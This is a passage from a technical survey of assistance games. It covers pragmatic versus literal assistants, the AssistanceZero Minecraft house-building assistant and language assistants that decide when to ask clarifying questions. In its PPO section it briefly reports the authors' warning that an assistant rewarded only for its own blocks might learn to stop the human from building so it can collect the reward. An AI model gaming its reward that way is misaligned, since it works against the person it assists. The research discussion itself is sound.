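In the solutions, the human teaches the assistant, although nobody programmed this behavior. In one kitchen, a sandwich needs one unit of meat and two of bread, and soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The assistant starts with the meat. A human acting alone who wants soup might begin with any ingredient, so the assistant would learn little from seeing them take bread. In the best joint solution, the human prepares tomatoes if they want soup and does nothing if they want a sandwich. When the human waits, the assistant infers that they want a sandwich, because a human who wanted soup would have taken tomatoes.

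The human can sometimes wait a turn and still get the meal they want. If each player has two turns, they can prepare four units between them. Soup needs all four and a sandwich only three, so a human who wants a sandwich has a turn to spare.

In the tests with three ingredients, the joint solution always produced the right dish, while a human acting alone with a literal assistant failed up to half the time. Malik and colleagues then paired different humans with assistants that expected different behaviour. The table shows how often each pair made the right recipe out of four.

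| Actual human | Pragmatic assistant, expects no mistakes | Pragmatic assistant, expects mistakes | Literal assistant, expects no mistakes | Literal assistant, expects mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, makes no mistakes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Teaches, makes mistakes | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Acts alone, makes no mistakes | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Acts alone, makes mistakes | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

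Whether the human taught mattered much more than how the assistant interpreted the teaching. With humans who taught, a literal assistant that expected no mistakes did as well as the pragmatic assistants. Ho and colleagues found something similar in human data. A standard algorithm that did not expect teaching still inferred the colours' rewards better from teachers' routes than from the routes of people who were not teaching.

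In a pilot study, 12 people cooked with both kinds of assistant on a screen. The pragmatic assistant did significantly better when there were five recipes, but about the same when there were two, three or four. Ten participants preferred it. Participants knew which assistant expected teaching, which may have influenced their answers, although many said they had behaved similarly with both. One had chosen ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes quickly with both assistants.

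### Agreeing on what an action means

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) had already computed teaching solutions for a smaller kitchen. With four recipes and a fairly reliable human (β = 5), the pair succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 46% when the human ignored the assistant's uncertainty and the assistant took the human's actions literally. With a very noisy human (β = 1), the success rates fell to 29% and 24%, because such a human cannot send clear signals.

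Their solution requires the human's choices and the assistant's interpretation to match, and more than one pairing can work. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a human can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing the blue button for the blue object is the natural code, but using it to ask for the red object works equally well if both players follow that code.

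A planner can choose one code for both players, but a real human has not seen the plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their best pair of strategies assumes the players coordinate perfectly before the human learns the goal. Fisac and colleagues suggest that assistants should favour the codes people find most natural. Players who meet repeatedly can also learn a code. In the method of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the human follows the same rule for long stretches while the assistant adapts to it using the reward it sees after each round.

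### The most a literal assistant can infer

If the assistant is literal, a single human action may not be enough to correct it, however carefully the human chooses. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac calculate the limit. They consider an assistant that expects a perfectly rational human acting alone, who chooses evenly among the actions that are best for their goal. Suppose the true goal has k best actions, the only other possible goal has m, and action h is among the best for both. The assistant expects h with probability 1/k under the true goal and 1/m under the other. If b is the starting belief in the true goal, Bayes' rule gives

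b′ = (b/k) / (b/k + (1 − b)/m) = mb / (mb + k(1 − b)).

This is always below 1. If k and m are equal, the belief does not change at all.

In their example, a human and an assistant are building one of two shapes. They have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, with the human going first. The wide shape needs both blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A human who wants the wide shape has one good move (k = 1), and a human who wants the tall shape has two (m = 2). After the human places a block at the side, the belief in the wide shape is

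b′ = 2b / (1 + b).

If the belief starts at 0.2, it rises only to one third. The assistant still thinks the tall shape is twice as likely, so it puts its block on top and finishes the wrong shape. The human could put their own block on top instead, but the assistant would then be certain that they wanted the tall shape, so no move gets the human what they want. The same is true for any starting belief below one third.

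The block game ends too soon for the human to repeat the signal. In a longer task, each signal would double the odds, raising the belief from 0.2 to one third, then to a half and then to two thirds.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a related problem when simulated humans taught a robot which parts of a map were valuable. Teaching worked best when the robot expected a moderate number of mistakes. A robot that expected none would predict the same route for many goals, so the human had no way to show which goal was right.

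### One round of reasoning

Lazarski and Fisac's solution is to reason about the other player once more. The program computes four policies in order:

1. a human who acts alone;
2. a literal assistant that expects this human and sometimes makes mistakes;
3. a human who expects that assistant and chooses actions with its response in mind;
4. a pragmatic assistant that expects this teaching human.

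Only the last of these runs in the real task.

In the block game, each correct placement earns 1 and each wrong one costs 1. Suppose the belief in the wide shape is 0.2 and the literal assistant in step 2 has a β of 1. After seeing a side block, it adds another side block with probability 0.34. After seeing a top block, it wrongly adds another top block with probability 0.12. The human in step 3 therefore expects these rewards:

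| Human's goal | Place a block at the side | Place a block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A human who wants the tall shape now has a reason to build upwards, because the assistant might misunderstand a block placed at the side. The pragmatic assistant therefore concludes that a human who places a block at the side wants the wide shape. If the human always takes the action with the higher value, the assistant's belief in the wide shape goes to 1, whatever it was before.

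This conclusion depends on the imagined assistant making mistakes. If it made none, a human who wanted the tall shape would earn 2 with either move, and a human who wanted the wide shape would earn 0 with either. Neither would prefer one move over the other, so the choice would reveal nothing about the goal. The conclusion also depends on the human choosing reliably. With the values in the table, a side block raises the belief from 0.2 to about 0.71 if the human's β is 5, but only to about 0.31 if β is 1.

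Lazarski and Fisac proved that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies in what they call action-separable games. In these games, every goal has teaching actions that no other goal shares. The pair must also be able to earn as much reward while teaching as if the assistant had known the goal from the start. Once the program has the values for each known goal, the computation grows only with |Θ| · |A_H| · |A_R|.

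These conditions exclude many tasks. A game with ten goals and four human actions cannot qualify, because at least two goals would have to share an action. The office supplies task does not qualify either, because the human with θ = 0.49 has to give up 0.02 to teach. Lazarski and Fisac tested the method without human participants, only by calculating beliefs in the two-shape block game. In that game, the pragmatic assistant could become nearly certain of the true goal even from a starting belief of 0.01.

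### What if the human is not teaching?

A pragmatic assistant may draw the wrong conclusion from someone who was just getting on with the task. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compared this mistake with the opposite one, in which a literal assistant works with a teacher. Let H₀ be a human who acts alone and R₀ the literal assistant, which is the best response to H₀. Let H₁ be a teacher who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and R₁ the pragmatic assistant, which is the best response to H₁. If U is the reward they share, then

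U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The outer inequalities hold because each assistant is the best response to its own human, and the middle one holds because teaching improves on acting alone. In any game with a shared reward, a pragmatic assistant with a non-teacher therefore never does better than a literal assistant with a teacher. Malik and colleagues found the same order when the humans made mistakes and the assistants expected them to, with success rates of 97%, 75%, 48% and 41%.

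Milli and Dragan then tested both assistants on the routes that people had taken in Ho and colleagues' coloured grid, where each assistant had to infer which colours were safe. As the proof suggests, the pragmatic assistant did significantly worse with non-teachers than the literal one did with teachers. But even with teachers, the pragmatic assistant did slightly, though not significantly, worse than the literal one, when in theory it should have done better.

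One reason is that people differ. The teaching model was the better description of only 70.0% of the people asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal assistant's hardly changed. But the pragmatic assistant was still ahead in the simulation, so real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways.

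A blend of the two models predicted the teachers' moves much better than either alone, but giving it to the pragmatic assistant did not improve the assistant's inferences. Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with an example, adapted here to a kitchen. Suppose three people want soup and six want a sandwich, and one third of each group reaches for a knife. A model with these frequencies predicts actions well. But if the assistant starts by assuming that both dishes are equally popular, it will still consider them equally likely after someone reaches for a knife, although two of the three people who do so want a sandwich. A model that wrongly has two thirds of sandwich makers reaching for a knife predicts their actions less well, but it leads the assistant to the correct probability that the person wants a sandwich, because its error cancels the error in the assistant's starting belief.

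### Where the two results conflict

Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic assistant has an advantage even if its model of the human is wrong. It responds more to what the human does, which gives the human more control over the result and makes the assistant less likely to persist with a mistaken belief.

The block game shows that both this argument and Milli and Dragan's proof can be right. The table gives the average reward when the wide shape has a probability of 0.2 and nobody makes mistakes.

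| | Human teaches | Human acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic assistant | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Literal assistant | 1.6 | 1.6 |

These values follow Milli and Dragan's ranking. The literal assistant earns 1.6 with either human because it always finishes the tall shape, which is what most people want. The pragmatic assistant can build either shape. With people who act alone, it always gets the wide shape right, but it gets the tall shape wrong half the time because the human happens to start at the side.

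The designer chooses the assistant but not the human, so the ranking does not determine which assistant to build. The literal assistant has the better worst case, but the pragmatic assistant has the better average in this game if more than half of people teach. If the shapes were more evenly matched, with a starting belief of 0.3 in the wide one, only about one in seven people would need to teach.

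When the designer does not know who will teach, Milli and Dragan prefer the literal assistant because it is less sensitive to errors in the human model. But Lazarski and Fisac want the human to be able to correct the assistant, even if it sometimes misunderstands people who are not teaching. That control matters in a shared task where the human can respond to what the assistant does. In the coloured grid, people gave their whole demonstration before the assistant made its inference, so they could not correct it. Control also depends on people knowing the code. For example, someone who wants the tall shape has to know to start at the top.

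Lazarski and Fisac's argument does not explain why the pragmatic assistant failed to benefit from real teachers. Evidence from human observers suggests that its model of teaching may be at fault. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, showed people demonstrations from the grid task and asked them which colours were safe. Watching a teacher instead of a non-teacher multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5. Telling the observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate multiplied them by a further 1.14. People therefore gained from reading the demonstrations pragmatically, though much less than from the teaching itself.

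The same study included a simulated observer that was unsure whether it was being taught. It inferred the safe colours and the demonstrator's intentions together, and it correctly judged that the teachers were more likely to be trying to inform it. An assistant could also treat whether the human is teaching as a hidden variable, and rely on a pragmatic reading only when the human's behaviour supports it.

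## Building houses in Minecraft: tree search with a learned belief

The kitchens and block-stacking tasks had so few possible goals that a planner could store a separate probability for each one, but a Minecraft player could have any of an astronomical number of house designs in mind. Laidlaw and colleagues developed the AssistanceZero algorithm for this problem. It trains a neural network to predict the house from what the player has done so far, then uses those predictions to plan with Monte Carlo tree search.

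### A house as the hidden goal

Minecraft players build things out of cubic blocks. The real game is too slow for training, so the researchers wrote a simulator that runs about 100 times faster and can also connect to the real game. They call the task the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, or MBAG.

The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The human and the assistant act at the same time. At each step, a player can do nothing, move one location in any of six directions, break a block or place one. Because a player has to choose a location and a block type, there are more than 20,000 possible actions. This total appears to include giving blocks to the other player, which is pointless in the version the researchers used because both players have unlimited blocks. Most actions are invalid at any given step, usually because the location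 is out of reach.

The goal θ is a complete blueprint that only the human can see. The blueprints come from an earlier project in which people built any house they liked. The researchers shrank some of the larger houses to fit a 9 × 8 × 8 space and kept a separate set of houses for testing. They put the number of possible goals at over 10⁴⁰⁰, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Nearly all of these would look nothing like a house. Real houses have floors, walls and roofs, so an assistant can guess the rest of a house from a few blocks.

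The reward depends on the edit distance d(s, θ), which is the smallest number of blocks that players must place or break to turn the current world s into the goal. If s′ is the next state, the reward is

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ),

so a correct placement or removal earns 1 and an incorrect one costs 1. (The formula printed in the paper has the two terms reversed, but its text gives the reward this way.)

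### Why trial and error taught the assistant to do nothing

With a fixed human model, the game becomes an assistance POMDP. The researchers first tried to solve it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement learning method. PPO plays many games and makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. It is model-free, so it doesn't learn to predict what the human will do or what the goal is.

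The first PPO assistant contributed nothing. The simulated human placed or broke 203 blocks with its help and 200 without it. Suppose an assistant places a block that has probability p of being correct. Its expected reward is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which is negative unless p is above one half. An untrained assistant is almost always below that, so PPO soon learns that doing nothing, which earns 0, is better than building. The assistant then stops placing blocks and has little chance to discover when placing them would pay.

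The reward is also a noisy measure of how well the assistant is acting. Both players receive it, so it varies with the human's actions, which the assistant barely controls. Even a sensible guess about the house sometimes loses a point, and a game lasts up to 1,500 steps.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried 21 variants of PPO. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but it changed the assistant's objective. They warn that such an assistant might learn to stop the human from building so that it could earn the reward itself. The best variant used this reward, had no memory, and received a direct signal during training about which type of block belonged at each location where it built. It completed 7% of the house.

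One of the other variants was also trained to predict the whole house. This lowered the assistant's share from 7.2% to 2.8%. Learning to predict the goal was therefore not enough when the method for choosing actions did not use the prediction directly.

### One network, four predictions

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by combining tree search with a neural network. A Go program knows the rules and sees the whole board, so it can work out the position each move leads to. The Minecraft assistant also knows the rules, but it must predict the human's next action and the blueprint.

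Its network is recurrent, which means that it carries a memory from one step to the next. Its input at each step includes the blocks in the world, the positions of the players and which player last changed each location. From the history H of everything seen so far, four output layers, or heads, produce

- a policy π(a | H), the probability of each action the assistant might take;
- a value V(H), the total discounted reward still to come;
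- a goal prediction p(θ | H), which gives the probability of each block type at each location;
- a human prediction p(h | H), the probability of each action the human might take next.

AlphaZero's network has policy and value heads but no goal head. Here, the goal head's predictions serve as the belief, although the program never applies Bayes' rule. The simulated human's blueprint is available during training, so each prediction can be scored against it. A network with the best possible average score would give the same block probabilities as Bayes' rule, for houses and humans like those in training.

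### How the search works

Each node of the search tree stands for a history, as in POMCP. A simulation starts from the present and proceeds as follows.

1. Choose the assistant's action with the selection formula below.
2. Draw the human's action from the human head.
3. Use the game's rules to compute the next state, and add both actions and the new state to the history.
4. Estimate the reward from the goal head.
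5. Repeat until the history is one that the tree does not contain yet. Add it, and run the network on it to get new predictions.
6. Pass the discounted rewards, plus the value head's estimate of what comes later, back up the path, and update the averages.

The value head replaces the random moves with which ordinary tree search finishes a simulation. The selection formula picks the action with the highest value of

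Q(H, a) + c · π(a | H) · √N(H) / (1 + N(H, a)),

where Q(H, a) is the average score of action a so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. N(H, a) is the number of simulations that chose it, N(H) is the total for all actions, and c sets the weight of the second term. Unlike the UCB bonus, this term depends on the network's policy. An action that the search has not yet tried gets the average score of the others as its Q.

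Suppose that after 16 simulations, with c = 1, the search has placed a stone block 12 times, with an average of 0.7, and moved left 4 times, with an average of 0.5. If the policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, their totals are about 0.85 and 0.74. An untried action with a probability of 0.15 has a total of 0.65 + 0.60 = 1.25, so the search tries it next. An untried action with a probability of 0.001 has a total of only about 0.65, so the search will probably never try it. UCB would have to try every action once, which is impossible here because the assistant runs only 100 simulations per step in training and 20 in testing.

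The search also chooses each action in two stages, first the type of action, such as placing a block, and then the location and block type. After all the simulations, it picks an action with probability proportional to N(H, a)^1.5, which favours the actions it has tried most.

### A simulated human without a fixed goal

POMCP keeps the simulated human consistent by sampling one goal for each simulation. AssistanceZero never samples a goal, but its simulated human can be just as consistent, because the network head that predicts the human's actions takes the simulated history as input.

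In the soup-or-sandwich kitchen, the human first reaches for a tomato with probability 0.5. That raises the belief in soup to 0.84, so the probability of a second tomato is

0.84 × 0.7 + 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.62.

The probability of two tomatoes in a row is therefore 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.31, the same as if the program had drawn one goal and kept it. Averaging over goals fails only if the program uses the same average at every step, ignoring what the simulated human has already done.

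The reward estimate has a similar subtlety. It averages the reward over the predicted goals,

R̂ = Σ p(θ | H′) · R(s, h, a; θ),

where H′ is the history after both players have acted. The human's action is evidence about the goal, so the program has to take it into account when it estimates the human's own reward. If it used the earlier prediction, a block that the human had just placed would look like a guess, when in fact people mostly place blocks where they want them.

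AssistanceZero estimates the assistant's part of the reward using the goal prediction from before it sees the human's action, and the human's part using the prediction from after. Suppose that in the kitchen the belief in soup is 0.6, and the assistant serves soup at the same moment as the human reaches for an ingredient. If the human takes a tomato, the belief rises to 0.84 and the estimated reward is 6.8. If they take bread, it falls to 0.36 and the estimate is −2.8. Both are equally likely, so the average is 2.0. The original belief gives 2.0 directly, whichever ingredient the simulation draws. The earlier prediction is enough for the assistant's reward because the assistant chooses its action without knowing the goal, so the action reveals nothing about it.

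The two methods have the same average when beliefs are exact, but only approximately the same average with a trained network, because the network's predictions before and after an action aren't guaranteed to be consistent with Bayes' rule.

### Why block-by-block predictions are enough

The goal head produces 11,000 numbers, one for each of ten block types at each of 1,100 locations, because a list of 10⁴⁰⁰ probabilities would not fit in any computer. This factored belief describes the house one location at a time and does not record which blocks tend to appear together.

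No information about the immediate reward is lost, because the edit distance is a sum over locations and placing a block changes only one term. The expected reward for placing stone at location x therefore depends only on p, the probability that the blueprint has stone there, and equals 2p − 1.

The lost information would matter for questions about several blocks at once. Suppose a wall of four blocks will be either all stone or all wood, with equal probability. The goal head can only give each block a 50% chance of being stone. If the program treated the blocks as independent, it would put the chance of an all-stone wall at 1/16 instead of 1/2. A player who cared only about finished walls would need an assistant whose belief represents how the blocks depend on each other.

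The four blocks are also linked because seeing one reveals the other three. A fixed table of probabilities would not capture this link. The network updates its prediction for every location whenever the history changes, and it has learned from houses whose walls are mostly one material. If the human places a stone block, the network can raise the probability of stone along the whole wall.

The same thing happens inside the search tree. Suppose the assistant waits for one step while the human places the first block of the wall, and then places the other three itself. With a discount factor of 0.95, as in the experiments, and perfect predictions, this plan is worth

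0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ ≈ 2.71.

The search runs the network on the simulated history, so its estimate of the plan's value accounts for learning the material before building starts. If it kept its initial predictions instead, it would assign a value of 0 to each of the three blocks and no benefit to the plan. The factored belief can therefore support planning that depends on links between blocks, as long as the network has learned how evidence about one block changes the predictions for the others.

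### Training the four heads

In training, the program alternates between playing and learning. It plays in 256 simulated worlds at once, choosing the assistant's actions by search, and then adjusts the network to reduce the average over all steps of

λ₁ · KL(π_search ‖ π) + λ₂ · (V − G)² − λ₃ · log p(θ | H) + λ₄ · KL(p ‖ p_old) − λ₅ · log p(h | H).

The first term moves the policy towards the choices made by the search. The second term moves the value estimate towards G, the discounted reward that followed. The third and fifth terms penalise the network for giving a low probability to the true blueprint or to the human's actual action. The weights λ₁ to λ₅ set the importance of each term.

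The fourth term compares the new goal prediction with the one the network made when it first saw that history. Without this term, the goal head tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, and the assistant's share of the house fell from 25% to 18%, although the margins of error overlap. Removing the network's memory reduced the share to about zero, whereas PPO had worked slightly better without memory.

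### Results with a simulated human

The team tested each assistant in 1,000 games with houses it had never seen. The simulated human was the imitation-based model used in training, described below.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the human | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
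| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search in the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated human 42 of 200 actions, and the pair completed 9 percentage points more of the house. This increase was smaller than the 27% of the house that the assistant built because the human built less.

The two algorithms trained with different amounts of computation. According to the published settings, AssistanceZero collected about 8.2 million steps of play and ran 100 simulations at each step, while PPO collected about 4.9 million steps and ran no simulations. More training might have helped PPO, though probably not much once it had learned to do nothing.

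### What the search contributes

In the last row of the table, the assistant drew its actions from the policy head without searching, and it did as well as the version that searched. Laidlaw and colleagues ran this test to show that AssistanceZero did not beat PPO merely by computing more before each move. The result also means that the trained assistant can run without search.

Search is still useful in training. Every step of the search produces a choice based on simulated consequences, and the policy head learns to imitate that choice. The next search starts from this better policy and can improve on it again. By the end of training, the network may have learned most of what a short search could add.

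The test search also used only twenty simulations, roughly as many as an older graphics card could run at the speed of the game. A search with thousands of simulations might have found better actions, but the team did not report one.

Another possibility is that looking ahead doesn't help much in this task. The human reveals the goal whatever the assistant does, as with the robot arm and the folder program, where much simpler planners did well. The assistant also cannot ask questions. With a discount factor of 0.95, a correct block placed 20 steps from now is worth only about 0.36 times as much as one placed now, so long plans add little value.

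The published experiments show that the whole method works much better than PPO, but not how much of the gain comes from search. They don't include an assistant with the same goal head and no planning, which would have been a useful comparison. Such an assistant would walk to the nearest location where some block has a probability above one half and place that block there, which is close to Fern and Tadepalli's myopic rule. If it had also built about a quarter of the house, the goal predictions would account for nearly all of the gain.

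### Eight models of a Minecraft player

The assistant learns by playing with a simulated human, so the realism of that simulation limits how good the assistant can be. The team built eight human models of three types.

Two were purely reward-based and learned to build a known house as efficiently as possible, one with PPO and the other with AlphaZero. The PPO version included a bonus for varied behaviour, which made it roughly Boltzmann-rational.

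Three models imitated real players through behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to predict a person's next action. The data came from 18 games by five people. In half of them the player built alone, and in the other half an experienced Minecraft player helped without seeing the blueprint. One model was trained on the solo games, one on the assisted games and one on all 18. With so few games, the team had to create extra training examples from them, for example by randomly swapping the block types so that the same wall appeared in different materials.

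The last three used piKL, an existing method for making game programs both strong and human-like. It runs a tree search in which the policy in the selection formula comes from one of the imitation models. A small c lets the search follow the reward, and a large c keeps it close to what people do. With c = 10, the simulated player had built 60% of the house after five minutes, compared with 42% for real people. With c = 50, it had built 36%. The team chose c = 30, which gave 44%. The piKL player's search treats the assistant as doing nothing, so unlike the pedagogic humans in the previous section, the player does not plan to teach the assistant.

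The team compared the models with real players by measuring how well each model predicted people's actions and how fast it built a house alone. Cross entropy measures prediction error, so lower is better. If it uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 1.98 means that the model typically gave the action a person took a probability of about 14%, while a score of 6.85 means about 0.1%. The team also trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all eight, for 100 games per pair. The last column gives the median number of actions the simulated humans needed with that assistant. Without an assistant, the median was 241.

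| Human model | Cross entropy | House completed after 10 minutes | Actions with an assistant trained on this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 227 |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 212 |
| Imitation, solo games | 2.11 | 30% | 204 |
| Imitation, assisted games | 2.13 | 40% | 190 |
| Imitation, all games | 1.89 | 41% | 201 |
| piKL, solo games | 2.18 | 66% | 181 |
| piKL, assisted games | 2.25 | 74% | 176 |
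| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 75% | 182 |
| Real people | – | 80% | – |

The reward-based models predicted people very poorly and built far too fast. The imitation models predicted people best but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated and led to situations the real players never encountered. The piKL models predicted people slightly less accurately than the imitation models but built at nearly the speed of real people.

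Assistants trained with piKL players also worked best with unfamiliar partners. When Laidlaw and colleagues used the imitation model based on all games as the simulated human, it needed 166 actions with the assistant trained on that same model and 159 with the assistant trained on the matching piKL player. The difference is small for 100 games, but it is consistent with the other results. The most accurate predictor of people's actions was not the best training partner, and Milli and Dragan had found a similar gap between predicting teachers' moves and inferring what they meant.

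No assistant helped every partner. The PPO human needed 389 actions alone and more with every assistant, up to 537. It completes 96% of a house within five minutes, so an assistant has little time to learn about the blueprint, and the human has to undo the assistant's mistakes.

### Building with real people

For the remaining tests, the team used the assistant trained with the piKL player based on all games. They compared it with two assistants that learned by imitation, an approach modeled on how companies train language assistants.

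The first resembled a code-completion tool. It learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict what a human would do without seeing the blueprint, and acted when it was confident. The second started from that network and learned, through supervised fine-tuning, to copy the experienced player in the assisted games. With the piKL player as the human, each saved only four or five actions out of 245. AssistanceZero saved about 65 and built 26% of the house.

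Sixteen people then took part in a study in the real game. Each had a different house and built it five times, first for practice and then once alone, once with AssistanceZero, once with the fine-tuned assistant and once with an experienced human player. The order of these four conditions varied between participants to balance out the effect of practice. The participants did not know what kind of assistant they had, and none of the assistants had seen the houses before.

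| Assistant | Average helpfulness rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to imitate an expert | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Human expert | 4.0 |

The margins of error on these ratings are 0.3 to 0.5. People also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. An assistant trained only with simulated players was therefore useful to real ones, although clearly less helpful than the expert.

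The participants were especially impressed by how the assistant reacted to corrections. In one game that Laidlaw and colleagues describe, the assistant had built the stone walls one block too high. When the human broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant helped remove the rest. In other games, it dug out a foundation after the human had marked the outline, or continued a roof that the human had started.

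Nobody programmed these behaviours, but a planner should produce them if evidence about one block of a house changes its predictions for the others. A human who wants high walls has little reason to break a block at the top, so the break is strong evidence that the blueprint has air there. The network has learned that walls are usually level, so it changes its prediction for the whole row. Removing each of the other blocks then has a positive expected reward.

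### Limits of the Minecraft results

The assistant's search used the exact rules of the game, so it could compute the effect of any pair of actions. The form of the reward was also given, so the assistant had to predict only the blueprint. In most everyday tasks, an assistant has to learn what its actions will do and what counts as progress.

The participants worked from a fixed blueprint on the screen, whereas people designing their own house would change their minds, or decide on the windows only after seeing the walls. All the goals were houses, and the test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses, so the results do not show how it would handle a bridge or a statue.

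The human model was also trained on limited data, from only five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before. The study with 16 others is good evidence that the model was realistic enough for this task, but a task with more varied behaviour would probably need much more data.

The fine-tuned assistant was a weak baseline for a related reason. It had only nine games by a single expert to imitate, although the team tried 540 combinations of training settings. The team also did not compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual next step in training language assistants. In RLHF, people compare single responses, but more than half of the Minecraft assistant's actions are movements, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. The results therefore show an advantage over imitation from a small set of examples,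 but not how AssistanceZero compares with RLHF where both can be used.

### Later work

Nobody appears to have repeated the Minecraft experiments independently. The closest reuse is BlockAssist, an open-source assistant from Gensyn, a company that runs a computing network for machine learning. According to Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist*, it follows the AssistanceZero setup but starts with only basic knowledge of the game's commands and retrains on recordings of its user's games. Retraining on these recordings could make up for the small amount of human data, but the announcement gives no measurements of how much the assistant helps.

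*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* offers theoretical guarantees that AssistanceZero lacks. However, its algorithms run in time polynomial in the number of states, and the hidden goal is part of the state. With 10⁴⁰⁰ blueprints, even a running time proportional to their number would be infeasible. AssistanceZero, by contrast, can take advantage of the similarities between houses.

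Other follow-up work extends the approach to language. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), described in the next section, uses the same assistance POMDP to decide when an assistant should ask a question. Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch a way to train language models in assistance games where another language model plays the human.

The choice of human model seems to matter as much there as in Minecraft. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained small language assistants with different simulated users. Some were language models instructed to play a person, and another had learned to imitate the human side of real chatbot conversations. The assistants did not plan or keep an explicit belief, so the experiment tests the effect of the training partner,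 not of search.

In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the simplest role-playing user won 51% of comparisons with the untrained version, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the imitation-based user won 58%. As in Minecraft, Suh and colleagues also tested the assistants with simulated users that were not used in their training. Both assistants scored about 89 out of 100 with the role-playing user. With the imitation-based user, the role-play-trained assistant scored 73 and the imitation-trained one scored 83. Using a larger language model to play the user did not improve results significantly, but using a larger imitation model did. A more capable role-playing model might therefore not make up for the lack of human data in an assistance game for language models.

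*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) presents a different way to build an assistant that leaves decisions to people. The assistant learns from existing text to maximise the human's empowerment, meaning their ability to bring about the changes they want, and it needs no further human feedback. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted a larger share of them.

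## Language assistants: deciding whether to ask or act

The Minecraft assistant could predict a house block by block because every house fits the same grid, but requests in ordinary language have no such structure. Someone who asks for a report on electric cars might want a buying guide, a market forecast or a history of batteries, and no designer could list every possibility. A language assistant therefore has to come up with candidate goals and judge how likely each one is. But it can also ask what the person means, so it has to decide whether a question is worth the user's time.

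### Instructions as evidence about a listed goal

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, a program that keeps a fixed list of goals but lets the human give instructions. CLIPS treats an instruction as evidence about the goal, alongside the human's movements.

The human model describes a person who has a goal, works out a plan π for both players and follows it with Boltzmann-rational choices. Now and then, the person mentions a few important steps of the plan. CLIPS writes such steps as a formal command c, such as "hand over the blue key". A language model then estimates how likely a person would be to put that command into the words u. After the human takes action h and says u, the update is

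b′(θ, π) ∝ b(θ, π) · P(h | s, π) · Σ P(u | c) · P(c | s, π),

where the sum runs over the possible commands. The program does not count its own actions as evidence. If it did, an assistant that had been standing still might conclude that the human's goal was one that needed no help.

One of the test tasks is a grid game in which the human wants one of four gems, some of them behind locked doors. If the human asks for a red key and there are three, CLIPS picks the one that would help the human reach the gem they seem to be heading for. On 30 such problems, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74. It averaged 0.55 when it used only the human's instructions and 0.31 when it used only their movements. The 100 people who judged the same problems averaged 0.67. GPT-4V, a language model from 2023 that can read images, averaged 0.29, barely better than guessing. In this game and a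 household simulator, the other methods that produced full plans needed 1.26 to 1.68 times as many steps as CLIPS.

CLIPS cannot ask which key the human means. It chooses actions by QMDP, which would assign no value to asking. It also updates the probability of each goal on its list separately, which is only possible when the list is short. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest planning over beliefs and asking clarifying questions as next steps.

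### Letting a language model propose the goals

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, by Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues including Zhi-Xuan (2026), takes up both suggestions. Their assistant, REVOIR, plays an assistance game in which the state includes the conversation so far, the actions include messages, and the goal θ is the user's intent, written as a sentence or a set of sentences. Fixing a model of the user turns the game into an assistance POMDP. POMCP and similar planners cannot handle open-ended messages and goals, so REVOIR looks only one question ahead.

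Its belief is a small set of particles, each with a written hypothesis θⁿ and a weight wⁿ. In the basic version, the program builds the set as follows.

1. It gives a language model the conversation and the previous hypotheses and asks for, say, five different readings of the request.
2. It has the model score each reading from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation.
3. It divides each score by the total, so that the weights add up to 1.

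These scores replace Bayes' rule. A language model can also calculate the probability of a text directly, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoided this because typos and the length of the text often distort the result. One weakness of the scores is that a reading scored 8 gets twice the weight of one scored 4, even if the conversation makes it a hundred times as likely.

### Comparing a question with an answer

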